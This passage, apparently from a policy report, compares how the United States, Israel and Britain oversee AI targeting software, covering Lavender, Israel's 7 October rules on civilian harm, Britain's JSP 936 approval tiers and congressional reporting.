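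An expiry date risks letting the rules lapse if Congress cannot agree on new ones. The Senate committee instead described its rules as temporary until the technology is mature enough to need less direct oversight, but it did not say who would decide when that had happened. A department eager to deploy a system may decide the technology is mature before its testers do.

Outdated law is also less of a danger in a bill that Congress rewrites every year. Members have added to the reporting rules for autonomous weapons in three successive defence acts, most recently by requiring waivers to be reported. If a definition fails, they can correct it within about a year. They may choose not to, though, and some people will defend a loophole that helps a large contractor.

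Requirements to record each strike, name the person responsible, notify Congress of exceptions and test a weapon before using it would have made sense in 2012 and probably still will in 2040. Definitions of "terminal guidance" or levels of software risk, however, may be outdated within five years. Congress could therefore put the requirements into law and leave the definitions to a directive, on condition that the Pentagon explains any change before it takes effect. At present, the Pentagon can explain a change to Directive 3000.09 up to 30 days afterwards.

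Statutory rules can also be too weak. If Congress adopted the "target class" exclusion, the Pentagon could still apply its stricter directive. But officials who wanted to relax it could say that Congress had decided such weapons were not autonomous.

### Secrecy and dependence on the Pentagon

Congress can enforce its rules only if it learns when someone breaks them. The Pentagon writes the yearly reports on autonomous weapons, decides which systems belong in them, and can put the important details in a classified annex. Members can read the annex but cannot discuss it with outside engineers who might spot a mistake. Deeks's point that few people have both a security clearance and technical knowledge also applies to congressional staff.

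*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. The drone manager leads the briefings to Congress on drone programmes, so a committee might hear about a drone's test results mainly from the official who had promised to deliver the drone.

Secrecy is often necessary. An enemy who knew that a drone mistook crane lorries for air-defence vehicles could use them as decoys. But publishing counts of reviews, waivers and serious incidents would reveal little of use to an enemy, and auditors with security clearances could read the classified details.

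Congress would learn more by giving the GAO or the inspector general direct access to target-selection records, and letting them choose which strikes to examine, than by requiring more reports from the same officials. Months after an attack, they could compare a sample of the records with satellite images and outside reports of civilian deaths, without delaying any commander. The section of the Senate committee's text that would require these records specifies only one report to Congress, a yearly one from the secretary.

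## Israel and Britain compared with the United States

Israel and Britain also have civilian governments, parliaments and military lawyers who can question their armed forces, but they check targeting software in different ways. Israel has used such software in a large war, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from officers who spoke anonymously. Britain has published detailed rules that cover it, but has not had to follow them in a war of that size.

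### How Lavender and the Gospel reportedly worked

The war in Gaza began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. Israel's military used several programs to find targets, including the Gospel, which proposes buildings, and Lavender, which marks people, according to Common Dreams. The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in the +972 Magazine article *‘Lavender’*, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI during the war.

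They said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence. One officer, quoted in Longreads (2024), said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he or she usually spent about 20 seconds on a target, only to check that it was male. The army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when a marked man came home, often to his family (The Conversation).

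The Israeli military disputes much of this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

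Both sides therefore agree that a person approved each target, but disagree about how much work the approval involved. They could both be partly right, because an army can formally require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of their own habit, and others may have taken longer.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught any women among them, but not a male teacher whom the program had mistaken for a fighter. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to examine the intelligence behind the name.

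The length of the list alone does not explain such short checks. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in under four weeks. An officer may have had to act quickly once a man came home, but someone could have checked his identity beforehand.

### The order of 7 October

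In a separate decision at 1 p.m. on the day of the Hamas attack, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, according to Kingsley and his colleagues at The New York Times (2024). Their article, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, is the main source on the decision and draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

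The order covered many kinds of target and let officers attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside. According to a passage quoted by Political Wire, the order had no precedent in Israeli military history.

The military also removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day, Country News reports. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, argued that officers might have treated the daily limit as a quota, according to Ynet. If so, the limit could have encouraged more strikes.

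A limit of 20 protects people only if officers can estimate how many are in a building. They made these estimates with a "crude statistical model", according to the Times investigation as summarised by Nukta. If the model predicted 15 civilians in a house where 40 were sheltering, an officer could approve the strike without breaking the rule.

The Forward reports that the army told the newspaper it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful methods. The army also said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians.

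The order took effect only about six and a half hours after the attack began, and it is unclear whether ministers or government lawyers reviewed it first. Several bodies could have examined it later. The Military Advocate General, the military's top lawyer, advises commanders on the law of war, decides whether to open criminal investigations, and follows the civilian attorney general's guidance on legal questions. A fact-finding team under the General Staff examines suspected breaches. The Supreme Court can hear petitions against military policy, and in 2006 it ruled that an independent investigation should follow each targeted killing.

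These arrangements have two weaknesses. Military lawyers who advised on a targeting policy may belong to the same organisation that later decides whether to prosecute someone for following it. Most review happens after a strike, and according to the Times, the military routinely failed to examine harm to civilians or punish officers afterwards.

### What the software did and what commanders allowed

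Lavender's error rate and the limit of 20 civilians could both lead to civilian deaths, but only the limit directly measures how much risk commanders were willing to accept. Suppose officers approve 100 strikes, each expected to kill 20 bystanders, and 10 of the targets are not fighters. If the estimates are right, the strikes kill 2,000 bystanders and the 10 misidentified targets, a total of 2,010 civilians. Perfect software would prevent those 10 strikes and reduce the total to 1,800. Keeping the faulty software but lowering the limit to five would reduce it to 510. Many real strikes would fall below the limit, so these numbers only illustrate how much more the limit can matter than the error rate.

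The two also reinforce each other. Under the old rule for ordinary fighters, an alert that a man had come home to his family would often have been a reason to wait, but under the new rule it could be the signal to attack. A list of 37,000 names would have led to fewer strikes if officers had needed a senior commander's permission whenever a family was present.

The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, helps to separate the effect of the rules from that of the software. The Israeli military tried to kill him in 2014, but he escaped. Before the main strike, it telephoned his neighbours and used a warning procedure called a "roof knock", according to Ynet. In 2023 it attacked without warning and killed him along with 20 members of his extended family, including a baby, The Forward reports. The military had known who he was for at least nine years, so it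 did not need Lavender to identify him.

The precautions of 2014 included a warning that gave al-Najjar a chance to escape. By 2023 the military was much less willing to risk letting a target escape. Other circumstances had also changed, as Israel had just suffered a far deadlier attack and feared another.

The order complicates the argument that weaker oversight leads people to take more risk, because senior commanders seem to have decided on 7 October to accept more risk and loosen the checks at the same time. They raised the number of civilians an officer could endanger and let lower-ranking officers approve the strikes, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the risk. An extra reviewer who shared the commanders' view of the emergency might have approved the order anyway.

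### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). They apply to weapons and to software that recognises objects or suggests courses of action. A program that ranks buildings for a commander therefore needs an ethical risk assessment in Britain, but Directive 3000.09 does not cover it in the United States. The British rules leave out search engines and low-risk office tools.

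Each major part of Britain's Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have proper checks. Its board must also send a yearly statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. By October 2025, 17 organisations had appointed such an officer, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The officers answer for how their organisation manages AI, but they do not build, test or certify systems, and their appointment does not establish who is responsible for a particular strike.

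Officials rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by combining the likelihood and severity of harm. The rating determines who must approve that use.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service or agency concerned, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A body for the whole ministry, such as its Investment Approvals Committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, or ministers "by exception" |

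The rules do not define what counts as an exception. AI used in physical attacks deserves "special attention", but it goes to ministers only if the risk is also high enough.

Another weakness of the rating is that JSP 936 recommends basing the level of approval on the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a program that recommends targets would be a severe risk on its own, but a person checks every recommendation. Officials could then rate the remaining risk as moderate, and the Army could approve the program without asking anyone outside the Army. If automation bias made the human check unreliable, the rating would be wrong and the program would have missed the senior scrutiny it needed.

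Some of the technical rules in JSP 936 are stricter. Developers must keep separate sets of data for training a model, testing it and having a separate team verify it. Because that team uses its own data, it can find mistakes that the developers' tests missed, though it may still answer to the same boss. JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, that a project identify other sources of information when a program advises an operator. In Minab, another source, such as a recent image, might have shown the school.

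Staff must safely halt a system that is causing severe harm or about to do serious damage. They must also withdraw a system that behaves outside its acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. These rules allow a quick response, but only if someone notices the problem.

The ministry describes parts of JSP 936 as an "aiming point", and teams that cannot yet comply can assess the risk and plan how to comply. In its October 2025 report, the ministry called the work "formative" and identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. The report draws on statements from the organisations it describes, so it is closer to a self-assessment than an audit. It gives no count of the systems that officials have refused, halted or sent to ministers. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) also examines practical difficulties in applying the rules.

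### What Parliament and outside experts can see

JSP 936 is ministry policy, so the ministry could adopt it, and can change it, without a vote in Parliament. Officials had already issued it internally by May 2024, about six months before the date on the public version, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024). By then, a House of Lords committee had studied AI in weapons, and ministers replied to its report in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

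Parliamentary committees can question witnesses and embarrass ministers, but they cannot block a weapon. The Commons Defence Committee heard evidence in July 2026 that touched on AI targeting, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Individual MPs can also put written questions to ministers. In October, one asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) records that the minister replied eight days later, listing talks at the United Nations, in NATO and elsewhere. The reply answered the question but gave MPs no information about any British system. A minister would find it harder to give a general reply if an MP asked how many systems officials had rated severe.

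The ministry has refused to give details of its AI programmes to the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which published its own list in *Killing By Code*. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, MPs would struggle to tell whether new targeting software had made mistakes more or less common.

The ministry also has an ethics panel with members from universities, industry and campaign groups. The panel can advise and challenge officials but cannot make decisions (Ministry of Defence, 2020). According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February, and its members asked to meet more often. The ministry had not yet confirmed the panel's future chair.

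The discussion in December was nevertheless useful. Members wanted operators to have practical ways to disagree with a machine, and warned that software used long before a strike can influence it without anyone noticing. They also suggested recording where different AI systems had informed a series of smaller decisions. Officials could use this advice before a system enters service, when changing the system would not delay any operation. The panel's minutes are public, but the Pentagon publishes nothing similar about its senior reviews.

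### Britain's own pressure for speed

The largest test of these rules will probably be the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. The government promised more than £1 billion for it, with a first working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027, according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the London defence think tank RUSI. The Army has already tried a related network, Project Asgard. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* quotes a reporter at a briefing who said the prototype included "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools".

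The project's core team wants "assurance, legalities, ethics and security" to "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". According to a report quoted in UK Defence Journal, this misunderstands safeguards, which by their nature slow things down. That is true of checks made during an operation, such as when a lawyer needs five minutes to examine a target. But the team has a point about work done earlier. If testers have already shown that a program works in open desert but fails in towns, a commander can trust it in the desert and keep the slow checks for towns.

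There is also a case for faster decisions. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, recommends changing how armed forces delegate authority so that they can act quickly and on a large scale, while keeping strong legal and ethical safeguards. Israel's leaders delegated the decision to strike and raised the limit on civilian harm at the same time, but Britain could let a major approve a strike without asking a general and still forbid the major to endanger a family.

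Political turnover may weaken ministers' role in these decisions. Britain changed its prime minister in the summer of 2026 and had three defence secretaries in a few months, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). A new minister asked to approve a risky system will depend heavily on the officials who explain it. Giving most of these decisions to a senior civil servant provides continuity, though voters cannot remove one.

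### Comparing the three countries

| | Israel | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse targeting software | Military leaders, who reportedly approved Lavender's lists | Depends on the risk rating, with ministers involved only by exception | No senior review for software that only recommends targets |
| Who can refuse a strike | Reportedly mid-ranking officers, or the high command for the greatest risks to civilians | Commanders, with legal advice | Commanders, with legal advice |
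| Time for a decision | About 20 seconds per target in one officer's account | No published figures | Minutes for some targets, months for others |
| Independent information | Officers reportedly did not have to read the raw intelligence | A separate team must verify models | A test office and outside auditors, though the test office has lost staff |
| What the public learns | Mostly leaks and official denials | Rules, minutes and yearly summaries, but few results | Laws, audits and court records, but not individual weapons reviews |

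On paper, Britain checks targeting software more thoroughly before it enters service than the United States does. The American system has stronger outside investigators, because the GAO and the inspector general can examine particular programmes and Congress can withhold money, so failures are more likely to come to light afterwards.

However, they do not always establish the facts. American officials told reporters in March that AI was an unlikely cause of the Minab strike. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that people failed to catch the error. Officials also told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, according to Drone Wars UK. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to rule out a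 target. These reports suggest that AI may have played a larger role than the earlier reports indicated, but outsiders cannot settle the question without the military's records.

The comparison with Israel is less even because most of the British evidence consists of rules that officials wrote in peacetime, while the evidence about Lavender comes from officers describing what they did in a war. A reader who saw only Israel's written rules might conclude that its analysts examine every target independently. British officers might also describe shortcuts if they had fought a similar war and spoken to journalists.

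The wars also differed in their targets. Lavender marked individual people, many of whom lived with their families in Gaza, one of the most crowded places in the world. American forces in Iran mostly reported striking military sites and equipment. An equally careless check could therefore lead to more bystander deaths in Gaza, even if the software made mistakes at the same rate. The 37,000 names on Lavender's list are also not comparable to the 13,000 targets struck in Iran, because marking someone is not the same as attacking them.

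Al-Najjar's case avoids some of these problems because the same military pursued the same man under different rules. It is better evidence than any comparison between Israel and Britain that commanders' tolerance of risk can change. However, it is only one case, and the two attacks took place in different wars.

Britain is not fully separate from the United States either. Cole and Wilkinson describe its reliance on American technology and the worry in Westminster that an ally could switch it off. JSP 936 requires the responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British standards, but an American supplier or the Pentagon may hold the information needed to judge this. If the two countries fought together, a British lawyer might follow stricter rules than an American one but read the same out-of-date database entry.
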